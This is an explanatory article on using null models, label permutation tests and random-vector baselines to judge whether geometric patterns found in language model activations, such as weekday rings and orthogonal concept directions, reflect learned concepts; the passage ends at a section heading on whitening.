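# Null models for judging whether representation geometry reflects concepts in neural networks

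## What claims about concept geometry say, and why they need a null model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Many recent papers in the field report that a network arranges concepts in a meaningful shape, such as the days of the week in a ring, numbers along a helix, or animal categories at right angles to one another. Some of these shapes reflect what the network learned about the concepts. Others would appear even if we shuffled the concepts' names, replaced the network's internal states with random numbers, or ran the same analysis on a network with untrained weights. A null model is a specified way of generating data that lacks the claimed structure but keeps other named properties of the real data. Comparing a result with what the null model produces shows how much of the result those properties don't explain. Neuroscientists faced this problem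 earlier, when they began to find similar shapes in brain recordings, and most of the available controls come from their work.

### From activations to a dissimilarity matrix

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand, called an activation. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions, and so measure the distance or angle between two activations.

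The activation at a word depends on the whole sentence up to that word as well as on the concept of interest. Researchers therefore average activations from many prompts that express the concept, and call this average the concept centroid. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) computes a centroid for each of the seven weekdays, which gives seven points per layer. Averaging discards the spread of activations around each centroid. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) keeps this spread by defining a concept's geometry as the full set of activations from samples that express the concept.

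The representational geometry of a set of concepts is their arrangement in activation space. Researchers usually describe it with a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table of the distances between every pair of concepts. For K concepts, the RDM contains K(K−1)/2 distinct distances, which is 21 for the seven days of the week and 66 for the twelve months.

Distances can be compared across systems even when raw activations can't be matched unit by unit. A brain scan, for example, has no unit that corresponds to unit 512 of an artificial network. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2008) proposed comparing the tables of distances instead, and the method, RSA for short, took the paper's name. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes RSA as estimating the activity patterns, computing the dissimilarity matrix, and correlating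 that matrix with another one. The other matrix can come from a second brain or network, from human judgments, or from a hypothesis, in which case it is a template.

For example, one might hypothesise that a model places the four seasons on a ring. The template counts steps around the ring, with one step between neighbouring seasons and two between opposite ones. The measured distances in this example are invented.

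| Pair | Measured distance | Rank | Template | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn–winter | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Spring–summer | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Summer–autumn | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Winter–spring | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Summer–winter | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Spring–autumn | 11 | 6 | 2 | 5.5 |

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank, gives tied values their average rank, and correlates the two columns of ranks. Here that gives 12/√(17.5 × 12), or about 0.83. Every neighbouring pair lies closer together than every opposite pair, so the ordering fits the ring perfectly. The score is below 1 only because the template has ties and the measurements have none. We cannot tell from the score alone whether 0.83 is impressive.

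### Five kinds of claim

There is no accepted theory of how language models organise meaning in space, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes in its review of competing proposals. So papers on geometry make rather different claims.

The most modest claim is that concepts are separable, meaning that a flat boundary, usually found by training a linear classifier, divides the activations for one concept from the rest. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that two classes can be separable under many different geometries, so we can infer little about shape from separability. Separability is also easy to confuse with containment, which is weaker because a region that contains a concept's samples may also contain many others. Tang and colleagues enclosed each concept in a simple region, a cone cut to a range of lengths, and the regions captured about 94% of new samples of their concept. For visual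 concepts, though, only 50% to 55% of the samples inside a region belonged to the concept, and a region with no discriminating power would give 50% on a balanced test set.

A stronger claim is that concepts are orthogonal, meaning that the directions encoding them are at right angles. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave models a task with a hidden rule that reversed without warning. In sessions where a model inferred the reversal from a single error, they found that it encoded the rule and the stimulus along roughly orthogonal axes. Earlier work had reported the same pattern in the human hippocampus.

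Claims about shape get the most attention. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found weekdays and months arranged in calendar order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They located the circles with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few learned directions. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) lists later examples, including a helix for numbers with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and curved surfaces on which Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line. Other papers report tree-shaped arrangements.

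Some papers claim instead that the distances match an outside standard of similarity, such as human ratings or relations in a dictionary. Kriegeskorte and Kievit give an example in which distances between pictures of six animal species in the lateral occipital cortex, a visual area of the brain, resembled people's judgments of biological similarity. Gupta and colleagues review a 2021 finding that language models' representations of colour reflect how people perceive colour.

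Finally, two models may share a geometry. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compares models by the Spearman correlation of their distance matrices. This is the same calculation as in the seasons example, with a second model in place of the template. It works even if the two models have different vocabularies or architectures.

### The dead salmon

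Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner for *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009). They showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Functional MRI divides the scanned volume into small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one for a change in signal while a photograph is on display. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the common threshold of p < 0.001, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. About eight voxels should pass that threshold by chance, and scanner noise tends to occur in clusters. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a threshold of 0.25.

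Researchers who study representation geometry also have many analyses to choose from. A model may have 32 layers, each with several token positions to read from, several distance measures and many planes to project onto. A researcher who looks through all the resulting plots and publishes only the one that looks most like a ring is reporting one of many tests.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that the whole field has this problem, and has it worse. They collect cases in which standard methods, from linear classifiers and sparse autoencoders to causal analyses, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They also fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an older language model. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive,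 and a simple classifier could predict the sentiment better than chance. Because this copy had never been trained, the classifier's success was not evidence of anything learned in training. Presumably the random layers preserved enough information about the input words for the classifier to use.

Correcting for multiple tests was enough to remove the salmon's apparent brain activity. Méloux and colleagues think interpretability needs more, because its data often fit several incompatible explanations equally well, a condition statisticians call non-identifiability. In the weekday ring, for example, a smooth curve fits the seven centroids equally well whether the model represents a continuous cycle or seven separate states, since everything between the points is interpolated. Gupta and colleagues had to disturb the activations between the days to distinguish the two, and they concluded that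 the model represents seven states. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. They also turn the comparison with a randomly weighted network into a formal test, but they consider beating that network only a minimum requirement.

### What a null model can rule out

One possible null model for the seasons example keeps the six measured distances fixed and assigns the season names at random. The scores from all 24 possible assignments form the null distribution, and the p-value is the share of those scores that are at least as high as the observed one. Eight assignments only rotate or flip the ring, so they also score 0.83. Another eight score 0, and the remaining eight score −0.83. The p-value is therefore 8/24, or one third. Even a perfect ring of four seasons is weak evidence, and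 better measurements would not lower the p-value.

With more concepts the possible assignments run into the millions, and researchers draw a random selection. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* is a typical case from neuroscience. Its authors correlated distances between neural responses with distances between locations on a screen, shuffled the location labels 1,000 times, and accepted the observed correlation as significant if it exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones. For B random draws, Méloux and colleagues use the standard formula

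p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed score) / (B + 1).

A small p-value means that the null model rarely produces a score as extreme as the observed one. It is not the probability that the null model is true, and it does not show that the researcher's preferred explanation is the right one. Every null model keeps some properties of the data and destroys the rest, so rejecting it supports only the claim that the score depends on some of the destroyed properties.

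| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Every activation and every distance | The link between names and activations | It matters which concept sits where |
| Random points with matched covariance | How much the activations vary in each direction | Clusters and any finer arrangement | There is structure beyond the overall spread |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the input text | Everything learned in training | Training contributed to the result |

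The choice of null model greatly changed the result in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026), which measured how well word categories separate in language models. The separation was hundreds of times larger than for shuffled categories, but only 1.1 to 1.75 times larger than for random points with the same covariance and no linguistic content. An algorithm had picked the categories by searching for compact groups, and it would find reasonably compact ones in almost any cloud of points. Shuffling destroys this compactness along with the meaning, so most of the hundreds-fold figure had nothing to do with language. The matched-covariance null is strict because real categories help create the covariance it preserves, so the remaining factor is a lower bound on what the models learned.

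### Chance, concept and use

Papers on geometry tend to treat three claims as one: that the structure is not due to chance, that it is due to the concept, and that the model uses it. A disputed result about weekdays shows how much these claims can differ. Engels and colleagues reported that phrases for times of day shift a weekday's activation around the ring of weekdays, with early times moving it towards the day before and late times towards the day after. This suggested that position on the ring encodes continuous time.

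Gupta and colleagues found the shift again, and it was systematic, so chance is a poor explanation. But it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activations about as far. It is therefore doubtful that the shift has to do with time of day. When they pushed activations along the ring, the model's prediction of the hour hardly changed, but a push of the same size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. The information the model uses to track the hour is therefore mostly off the ring.

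Attributing a structure to the concept is the hardest of the three, partly because people disagree about what would count. Weekday names occur in text in patterns that reflect the calendar, and *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) cites work that traces the ring to these statistics. This can be read as an account of how a model acquires the concept, or as a reason to doubt that anything beyond word statistics is present. A null model that keeps the word statistics would at least show whether the geometry contains anything beyond them.

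The analysis method can also produce apparent structure, because methods that search for concepts in low-dimensional spaces return a low-dimensional result whatever the input. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, therefore includes a set of random nouns as a control. The random nouns gave the expected results in two of the four models tested. In Gemma-3-27B, some genuine concepts scored below the random nouns, either because the concepts do not have the geometries tested or because the methods failed to find them.

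Neuroscientists have a strict convention for the word "representation". Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, reserve it for information that other parts of the brain use, and they add that purely observational methods cannot establish such use. A null model for distances cannot establish it either. That requires an intervention, which is far easier in artificial networks than in brains. Engels and colleagues altered activations on the circle while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did calendar arithmetic, and the effects on the answers supported the view that the models compute with the circle. This is compatible with the finding about hours, because a model can use the circle for one task, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday, and ignore it for another, such as answering what time a train leaves.

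### What varies when the network does not

A p-value requires some source of randomness, and it is not obvious that a neural network has one. Running a network twice on the same prompt produces identical activations, apart from rounding errors, whereas two brain scans of a person looking at the same picture differ.

The randomness lies in the researcher's choices. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, treat both the people and the stimuli in a brain experiment as samples from larger populations. If the experiment were repeated with new people and new stimuli, the variance of its result would be roughly

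σ²(total) ≈ σ²(subjects) + σ²(stimuli) + σ²(noise).

Each term has a counterpart in artificial networks. The choice of prompts plays the role of measurement noise. Twenty other sentences about Monday would give a slightly different centroid, and these errors inflate distances. Prompts can also change the geometry itself. *Context Is King* (2026) used prompts that put days, months, musical notes and other cyclic concepts into a scrambled order. The activations followed the scrambled order, and their correlations with the natural order were only between −0.05 and 0.12. A ring of weekdays therefore depends on the type of prompt as well as the model.

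The stimuli here are the concept items. The choice of items adds no uncertainty for weekdays, because a study can include all seven. It does add uncertainty for animals or emotions, because a study picks a few dozen out of hundreds and a different selection might form a different shape.

The equivalent of a subject in a neuroscience study is a training run with its own seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. Retraining a large model is expensive, so a typical paper analyses only one or a few released models. Gupta and colleagues used three, but those differ in architecture and training data as well as in seed. A result from Llama 3.1 8B alone is therefore a study of one subject. Repeating the analysis with new prompts is enough to support a claim about that model, but generalizing to other language models requires testing more of them.

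## Shuffling the labels

The test of the four seasons in the previous section was a label permutation test. Such a test requires no theory of how activations vary, because the only randomness comes from how the researcher assigns the labels. When there are too many possible assignments to try them all, we draw B of them at random. To get the p-value, we count the shuffled scores at least as high as the observed one, add 1, and divide by B + 1.

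### Why the formula adds one

The 1 stands for the true labelling. If the names are unrelated to the activations, the true labelling is like any other random labelling, so the observed score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. It ranks first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is also the smallest p-value that B shuffles can give.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that many genetics papers and software packages left the 1 out and divided the count by B. A test that uses this fraction rejects true null hypotheses too often, even though the fraction is an unbiased estimate of the p-value we would get from infinitely many shuffles. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, for example, the test rejects whenever at most one shuffled score reaches the observed one. Two of the 21 equally likely ranks satisfy this, so the false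 positive rate is 9.5%.

The error shrinks as the number of shuffles grows, but it still matters when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and those p-values will stay zero after any correction for multiple tests. A researcher who tests every direction in a large sparse autoencoder would have the same problem.

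Hemerik and Goeman (2014) proved in *Exact testing with random permutations* that the test is valid if the permitted shuffles form a group in the mathematical sense. In a group, leaving the labels unchanged counts as a permitted shuffle, each shuffle can be reversed by a permitted shuffle, and doing any two in a row gives a permitted shuffle. The set of all reorderings is a group, but the set of "balanced" permutations, which move exactly half of each category into the other, is not. Several papers used balanced permutations because they seem to break up the categories more thoroughly, but the test then rejects the null hypothesis too often. The test would also lose its guarantee of validity if we discarded every shuffle that leaves a weekday in its original place.

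### Moving rows and columns together

Each label in a dissimilarity matrix belongs to one row and one column, so shuffling the labels means reordering the rows and columns in the same way. Ecologists and geneticists call this the Mantel test, after Mantel's 1967 paper on whether cancer cases cluster in space and time.

Shuffling the entries of the matrix one by one gives a misleading p-value because it wrongly treats them as separate data points. The standard p-value for a correlation makes the same assumption. For example, with the four seasons, the ring template marks two of the six distances as long, and there are 15 ways to choose two distances out of six. In the example from the previous section, the true choice gives the highest score of the 15, so shuffling the distances individually gives p = 1/15, or about 0.07. Shuffling the names gives p = 1/3. The two values differ because 12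 of the 15 choices attach both long distances to the same season, as in summer–winter and summer–autumn. No ordering of four seasons on a ring produces that pattern, so these 12 don't belong in the comparison.

The difference grows quickly with more items. The seven days of the week have 21 pairwise distances, and the template contains seven each of one, two and three steps. Those values can be assigned to the 21 pairs in 399,072,960 ways, but only 360 of them correspond to a ring. Shuffling the pairs separately could therefore overstate the evidence for a perfect ring by a factor of about a million.

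Distances that share an item also vary together. Each weekday is part of six distances, so if unusual prompts about Monday shift its centroid outwards, all six tend to grow. Schütt and colleagues give this dependence as one reason that generalising to new stimuli requires special methods, since each new stimulus adds a whole row of distances. To estimate how much a result would vary with other stimuli, they resample whole stimuli rather than individual distances.

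### The smallest p-value a ring can give

N items have N! possible assignments of names. On a ring, we can rotate any assignment to N positions and reflect each result without changing any template distances, so there are N!/(2N) distinct orderings. If exactly one ordering scores highest, the smallest possible p-value is one divided by that number.

| Items on the ring | Distinct orderings | Smallest possible p |
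|---|---|---|
| 4 (seasons) | 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.017 |
| 7 (weekdays) | 360 | 0.0028 |
| 12 (months) | 19,958,400 | 0.00000005 |

A ring with fewer than six items cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however clean the measurements are. A researcher could gain some evidence by testing several small cycles together. If the seasons and the four compass points both form perfect rings, shuffling the two sets independently gives a combined p-value of 1/9.

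The smallest possible p-value is different for other shapes. On a line, only reversing the order leaves the distances unchanged, so N items have N!/2 distinct orderings, and with five items the smallest p-value is 1/60. Eight animals can be split into two unnamed groups of four in 35 ways, so the smallest p-value is 1/35, or about 0.029.

The weekdays have only 360 orderings, so testing all of them is better than sampling at random. About three in 1,000 random shuffles will reproduce the true ring, so the formula gives a p-value near 0.004 that changes from run to run. Testing all 360 gives exactly 1/360. With twelve months, random sampling is more practical, and the number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be.

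The weekday and month circles that Engels and colleagues found thus differ greatly in how much evidence their order can provide. A ring with all seven weekdays in order is about as surprising as eight or nine heads in a row from a fair coin. That is good evidence if the researcher looked at one ring in one layer, but rather weak evidence if they picked it from hundreds of plots.

### When shuffled data are not a fair comparison

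The argument for the p-value treated the true labelling as one more random labelling. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, the shuffled data are as likely as the data we observed. The assumption is plausible for weekdays, because if a model's activations had nothing to do with the calendar, we would have no reason to expect the true order over any of the other 359. But it fails for many other sets of concepts.

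A common mistake is to shuffle labels between individual items when the items come in families. Suppose a study uses four fish, four birds and four dogs, and asks whether the model separates animals that live in water. Only the fish have that label. There are 495 ways to choose four animals out of twelve, so if the fish form a tight cluster, the test can give p = 1/495. But the birds and the dogs probably form tight clusters too, because similar animals have similar names and appear in similar sentences. Any property that picks out one family would then give the same p-value, whether or not the model represents that property. The study has only three units, the families, and if we shuffle the label between them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/3.

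Labels that vary smoothly over space or time cause a similar problem, which ecologists have studied in detail. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of maps in which nearby places had similar values, as with temperature or elevation. The two maps in each pair were independent, so a valid test at the 5% level should have given a significant result for 5% of the pairs. With 50 sampling sites and the strongest smoothness they tried, the Mantel test gave one for 25% to 40%. With 200 sites, the rate was as high as 55%. They also compared the real elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon with an unrelated simulated variable that had the same smoothness as the prevalence of a parasitic worm there. The false-positive rate was 27.5%.

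These false positives occur because the test underestimates how much the correlation between two smooth maps varies by chance. The maps were independent, so there was no hidden common cause, and the average correlation was only 0.005 even in the conditions where the test did worst. But smooth maps each contain a few large hills and valleys, and these often line up, or fall opposite one another, by accident. Shuffling the sites of one map turns it into noise, which rarely correlates strongly with anything. The null distribution is therefore too narrow, and ordinary chance correlations look extreme. In effect, the test rejects the already implausible hypothesis that the maps are not smooth.

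A popular remedy is the partial Mantel test, which first removes the part of both distance matrices that geographical distance can predict. Guillot and Rousset found that it barely helped. A linear regression on distance captures little of the shape of a smooth map, so the residuals are still smooth and shuffling still destroys that smoothness. This is relevant to RSA because researchers can use the same kind of partial correlation there to remove a nuisance geometry.

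The problem arises only if both variables are smooth. Guillot and Rousset consider the ordinary Mantel test valid for asking whether a single variable has any spatial structure, as long as its statistical behaviour is the same everywhere. Most tests of a ring or a line are of this kind, because the template is fixed and the activations have no relation to it under the null hypothesis. The problem can arise when testing whether a model's arrangement of cities reflects their average income. The activations for cities may well vary smoothly over the map, because neighbouring cities appear in similar texts, and income varies smoothly too. Shuffling the city names would then produce far too many positive results. The same applies to years, words ordered by frequency, and successive tokens in a text.

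The solution is to use only shuffles that preserve the dependence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which uses permutations to compare neural networks, notes that its guarantees require this whenever samples come in groups. For the animals, a restricted test swaps labels only between whole families. If the question is about differences within families, the test shuffles labels only inside each family.

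For a regular sequence such as the years 1900 to 1999, we can shift the labels by a random number of years and wrap the end around to the beginning. Guillot and Rousset list this method, called shift permutation, among the alternatives for data on a regular grid. Neighbouring years stay neighbours except at the join. However, 100 years allow only 100 shifts, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Shifts also do not work for data with a steady trend, because wrapping places the highest values next to the lowest.

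For irregularly placed items, Crabot, Clappe and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially‐constrained permutation procedure*, generated random versions of a variable with about the same spatial smoothness as the original. This method corrected the false-positive rate in every scenario they simulated. They confirmed that the ordinary and partial tests reject too often, but in their simulations the bias decreased with the number of samples, whereas Guillot and Rousset saw it increase. The two studies used different designs, so a large sample doesn't guarantee a correct false-positive rate. Crabot and colleagues also found that the bias grew with the number of variables measured at each site. Activations have thousands of dimensions, but many are strongly correlated, so it is hard to say how far this result applies to them.

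### Refitting inside every shuffle

Many analyses use the labels before they compute a score. For example, a researcher may train a linear map to send each weekday's centroid to its place on a circle, and then plot the result. Seven centroids in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never lie in a subspace of five or fewer dimensions. A linear map with an offset can therefore send them to any seven positions, and the plot will show a perfect ring whatever the model has learned.

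A permutation test can catch this, but only if we train the map again for each shuffle. Retraining produces a perfect ring for all 360 orderings, so p = 1. If we instead keep the map trained on the true labels and shuffle the names afterwards, the other 359 orderings look worse and p = 1/360. In general, we should repeat every step that used the labels, including choosing a plane, training a classifier and removing outliers from each category. Steps that didn't use the labels, such as a principal component analysis of all the centroids, give the same result each time, so we can run them once.

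Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran both versions of the test on real data in *The Granularity Axis*. They had language models answer questions in 75 social roles, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank, and averaged the activations for each role. They sorted the roles into five levels of social scale, 15 roles in each. Their axis is the mean of the two highest levels minus the mean of the two lowest. In both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the roles' positions along this axis had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with their levels, and the average position rose at every step from level 1 to level 5.

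Part of this order follows from how the axis is built. Whatever the labels, the two high levels taken together must lie further along the axis than the two low levels, because the axis is the difference between them. This mainly leaves open where level 3 falls and the order within each end. Under shuffled labels, the two levels at each end are equally likely to fall in either order, since swapping levels 1 and 2, or levels 4 and 5, leaves the axis unchanged. Up to a quarter of random labellings can therefore put all five averages in perfect order.

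Qin and colleagues used four null models with 20,000 shuffles each. Three rebuild the axis for every shuffle, and the fourth keeps the original axis. The table below gives the p-values for Qwen3-8B. Its first column of results is for the first principal component, the direction along which the 75 roles vary most.

| Null model | Axis matches first principal component | Rank order of levels | Level 3 lies in the middle | Level 5 lies beyond level 4 |
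|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all 75 labels, rebuild | 0.0011 | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.32 |
| Shuffle roles between the two ends, rebuild | 0.0026 | 0.154 | 0.019 | 0.31 |
| Contrast 30 random roles with 30 others | 0.0014 | 0.132 | 0.020 | 0.32 |
| Keep the axis, shuffle the labels | none | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.42 |

The rank order has the smallest p-value that 20,000 shuffles can give when the axis is fixed, but it is not significant when the axis is rebuilt. In Llama, the p-values with the rebuilt axis were 0.07 to 0.09. Qin and colleagues therefore do not treat the whole order from level 1 to level 5 as independent evidence. The match with the first principal component is more convincing, because the analysis finds that component without the labels and random contrasts rarely align with it so closely. There is also moderate evidence that level 3, which was not used to build the axis, belongs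 in the middle. None of the tests distinguishes level 5 from level 4.

Another way to avoid the circularity is to build the axis from some items and test it on others. Qin and colleagues wrote matched descriptions for eight domains, such as housing and education, built the axis from seven, and measured the order of the levels in the eighth. The average rank correlation was between 0.89 and 1.00, depending on the model and the position in the text. This is better evidence for the order, but the descriptions came from a template. For example, level 5 was always a national authority coordinating policy across the country, and only the name of the policy changed. The axis may therefore have worked in the eighth domain because the descriptions shared so much wording.

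### Searching over layers

A researcher who tests the weekday ring at each of 32 layers and reports the best one has used the labels to choose the layer. If the tests were independent, at least one would give p < 0.05 by chance 81% of the time. Adjacent layers resemble each other, so the real figure is lower, but we can't say by how much without measuring it.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. This is too strict to be useful for weekdays, since even a perfect ring would get 32/360, or about 0.09. The max-statistic correction avoids this problem by repeating the search for each shuffle, computing the score at all 32 layers and keeping only the highest. We then use the usual formula for the p-value, comparing the best observed score with the best score from each shuffle. If no other ordering of the weekdays reaches the best observed score at any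 layer, p is still 1/360.

Each shuffle must reassign the names in the same way at every layer. If Monday and Thursday swap at layer 5, they must also swap at layer 6. This preserves the similarity between layers in the shuffled scores, so the correction is mild when the layers are nearly copies of one another and strict when they differ. Gröger and colleagues apply this rule when they search over pairs of layers from two models, where the same inflation occurs. In simulations with unrelated random data, they found that correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores, so the correction has to apply to the score that the researcher reports.

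The same procedure covers searches over token positions, distance measures or planes, provided the researcher kept a record of everything they tried. It works best when the shuffled scores have about the same spread at every layer. Otherwise, the layer with the widest spread sets the threshold for all the others. Converting each layer's scores to ranks among its own shuffles first helps prevent this.

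The alternative is to choose the layer in advance, which makes a correction for layers unnecessary. When Qin and colleagues moved from the 8-billion-parameter models to larger ones, they picked the layer at the same relative depth before looking at the results, for example layer 32 of 64 in place of layer 18 of 36.

### What shuffling cannot test

Some claims about geometry don't depend on the labels, so shuffling the labels can't test them. For example, how closely seven weekday centroids fit a circle doesn't depend on which day is which, so the fit is the same after every shuffle and the p-value is always 1. For the same reason, Qin and colleagues give no permutation test for their finding that the first principal component accounts for 53% of the variance between roles in Qwen3-8B. A shuffle can show that the weekdays are in calendar order around a ring, but testing whether they form a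 ring requires a null model that generates new points.

Shuffling the labels also does not test whether training the network produced the structure. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers, or probes, to tell from the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 whether a text favoured the short term or the long term. The texts did not explicitly mention time. On texts held out from probe training, the probes were about 80% accurate at layer 0 and 99.2% accurate at layer 26. As a control, the researchers trained ten probes per layer on shuffled labels, which scored about 50% at every layer. They concluded that the signal is "a learned property of the temporal concept" and does not come from the geometry of the activations.

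A drop in accuracy when the labels are shuffled doesn't show that a network has learned the concept. When the labels are random, nothing in the training texts can help a probe predict the labels of the test texts, so it will score about 50% on any network. If Méloux and colleagues had shuffled the sentiment labels for their untrained copy of BERT, the accuracy would also have dropped to about 50%, although that network had learned nothing. The gap between real and shuffled labels shows that the activations contain information related to the labels. That information may simply be the words of the text, and an accuracy of 80% at layer 0, where the model has done little processing, suggests that much of it is.

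The shuffled probes do test the pipeline. A score of 60% would have meant that information about the test labels had leaked into training, for instance because the researchers selected features using the full dataset. But this check can miss a leak when near-copies of the same text appear in both the training set and the test set. A probe can then memorise texts and score well on the real labels. If we shuffle the labels text by text, the copies receive conflicting labels, so memorising no longer helps and accuracy falls to 50%, as if there were no leak. To expose the leak, we would have to give all copies of a text the same shuffled label. Rios-Sialer and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping both members of each matched pair of texts on the same side of the split.

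The probe's performance on new texts is better evidence than the shuffle. Without further training, the layer-26 probe scored above 95% on a second set of texts, which used different vocabulary and, unlike the first set, mentioned time explicitly. A probe that relied only on the particular words of the first set would be unlikely to do this. The model therefore plausibly learned something general about short and long horizons, but to attribute the result to training, we would need to run the same probes on an untrained copy of the network.

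## Orthogonality and simplices in high-dimensional space

Shuffling the names of concepts can show that it matters which concept sits where, but some claims are only about shape. Two common ones are that concepts lie at right angles to one another and that categories form the corners of a solid figure. Judging these claims requires a comparison with meaningless points, which mostly show the same patterns in a space with thousands of dimensions. A dispute over how the language model Gemma arranges words for animals, plants and other categories shows how much of a published result this can explain.

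### What random points do

If two vectors of length 1 point in random directions in a space with d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them equals their dot product. We can rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, which makes the cosine equal to the other vector's first coordinate. That coordinate's distribution is symmetric around 0, so the average cosine is 0. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average by symmetry, so each averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

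In three dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.58, and every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) contrasts this with 768 dimensions, where the variance is about 0.0013 and the standard deviation about 0.036. In 2,048 dimensions, the width of the smaller Gemma models, the standard deviation is 0.022, and 95% of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle. Subspaces of more than one dimension behave similarly. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares its measured angles with a baseline of about 88.7 degrees between random subspaces in roughly 4,000 dimensions.

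A d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal ones it can hold grows exponentially with d (*Random vector generation of a semantic space*, 2017). For example, 593 random directions in 2,048 dimensions form 175,528 pairs, and we should expect only about one to have a cosine beyond ±0.1.

All this assumes that every direction is equally likely. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If nearly all the variance were spread evenly over 50 of the 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine would be about 1/√50, or 0.14, and a cosine of 0.1 between two unrelated concepts would be ordinary.

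Random points also form simplices. A simplex is a triangle, a tetrahedron, or the equivalent in higher dimensions. Any k points form one unless they lie in a flat space of fewer than k − 1 dimensions, which random points in d dimensions almost never do when k is at most d + 1. If the points are random unit vectors, the simplex is also nearly regular, because the distance between two vectors at angle θ is √(2 − 2cos θ), which is about 1.41 and varies by only about 1% in 2,048 dimensions. The seven weekday centroids also form a simplex, even if they look like a ring in a plot.

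Small sets of points are also easy to separate. To divide N points in d dimensions with a flat boundary, we need weights w and an offset b such that w·x + b is positive for one category and negative for the other. Requiring these values to be exactly +1 and −1 gives N linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If the points are in general position and N is at most d + 1, the equations have a solution for any labelling. A classifier can therefore split 2,049 such points in 2,048 dimensions perfectly, whatever their labels. Cover's theorem (1965) gives the number of separable labellings for larger sets, and with 4,098 points, half of all labellings are still separable. Perfect separation of a few hundred words is therefore not evidence that the geometry reflects a concept, and only accuracy on words the classifier has not seen can provide such evidence.

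### A hierarchy at right angles

A language model's last step gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. Each token has a list of weights called its unembedding vector, and its logit is the dot product of this vector with the final activation. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens, each with a 2,048-dimensional vector. These vectors are fixed weights, so they don't depend on the prompt.

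Park and colleagues took their concepts from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning and links each group to more general ones. They used 593 noun groups and 364 verb groups. A group's word list includes the words of every group below it, so the words for mammals are a subset of the words for animals.

Their theory starts from what a concept's vector should do. If we add the vector for "animal" to an activation, animal words should become more probable, but the odds of a mammal word against a reptile word should not change. From requirements of this kind, they prove that the parent's vector is orthogonal to the difference between child and parent:

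ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0.

The mammal vector is then the animal vector plus a vector orthogonal to it. The vectors for a set of categories such as mammal, bird and fish are the corners of a polytope, a solid with flat faces. If the model can set the categories' probabilities independently, the polytope is a simplex.

To check this on real weights, they first centre and whiten the unembedding vectors. If γ(y) is the vector for token y, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over the whole vocabulary, the whitened vector is

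g(y) = Σ^(−1/2) (γ(y) − μ).

For each group, they then use linear discriminant analysis to find the direction along which the average projection of the group's words is large relative to their spread. The concept's vector points in this direction, and its length is the average projection.

### What whitening does to the angles

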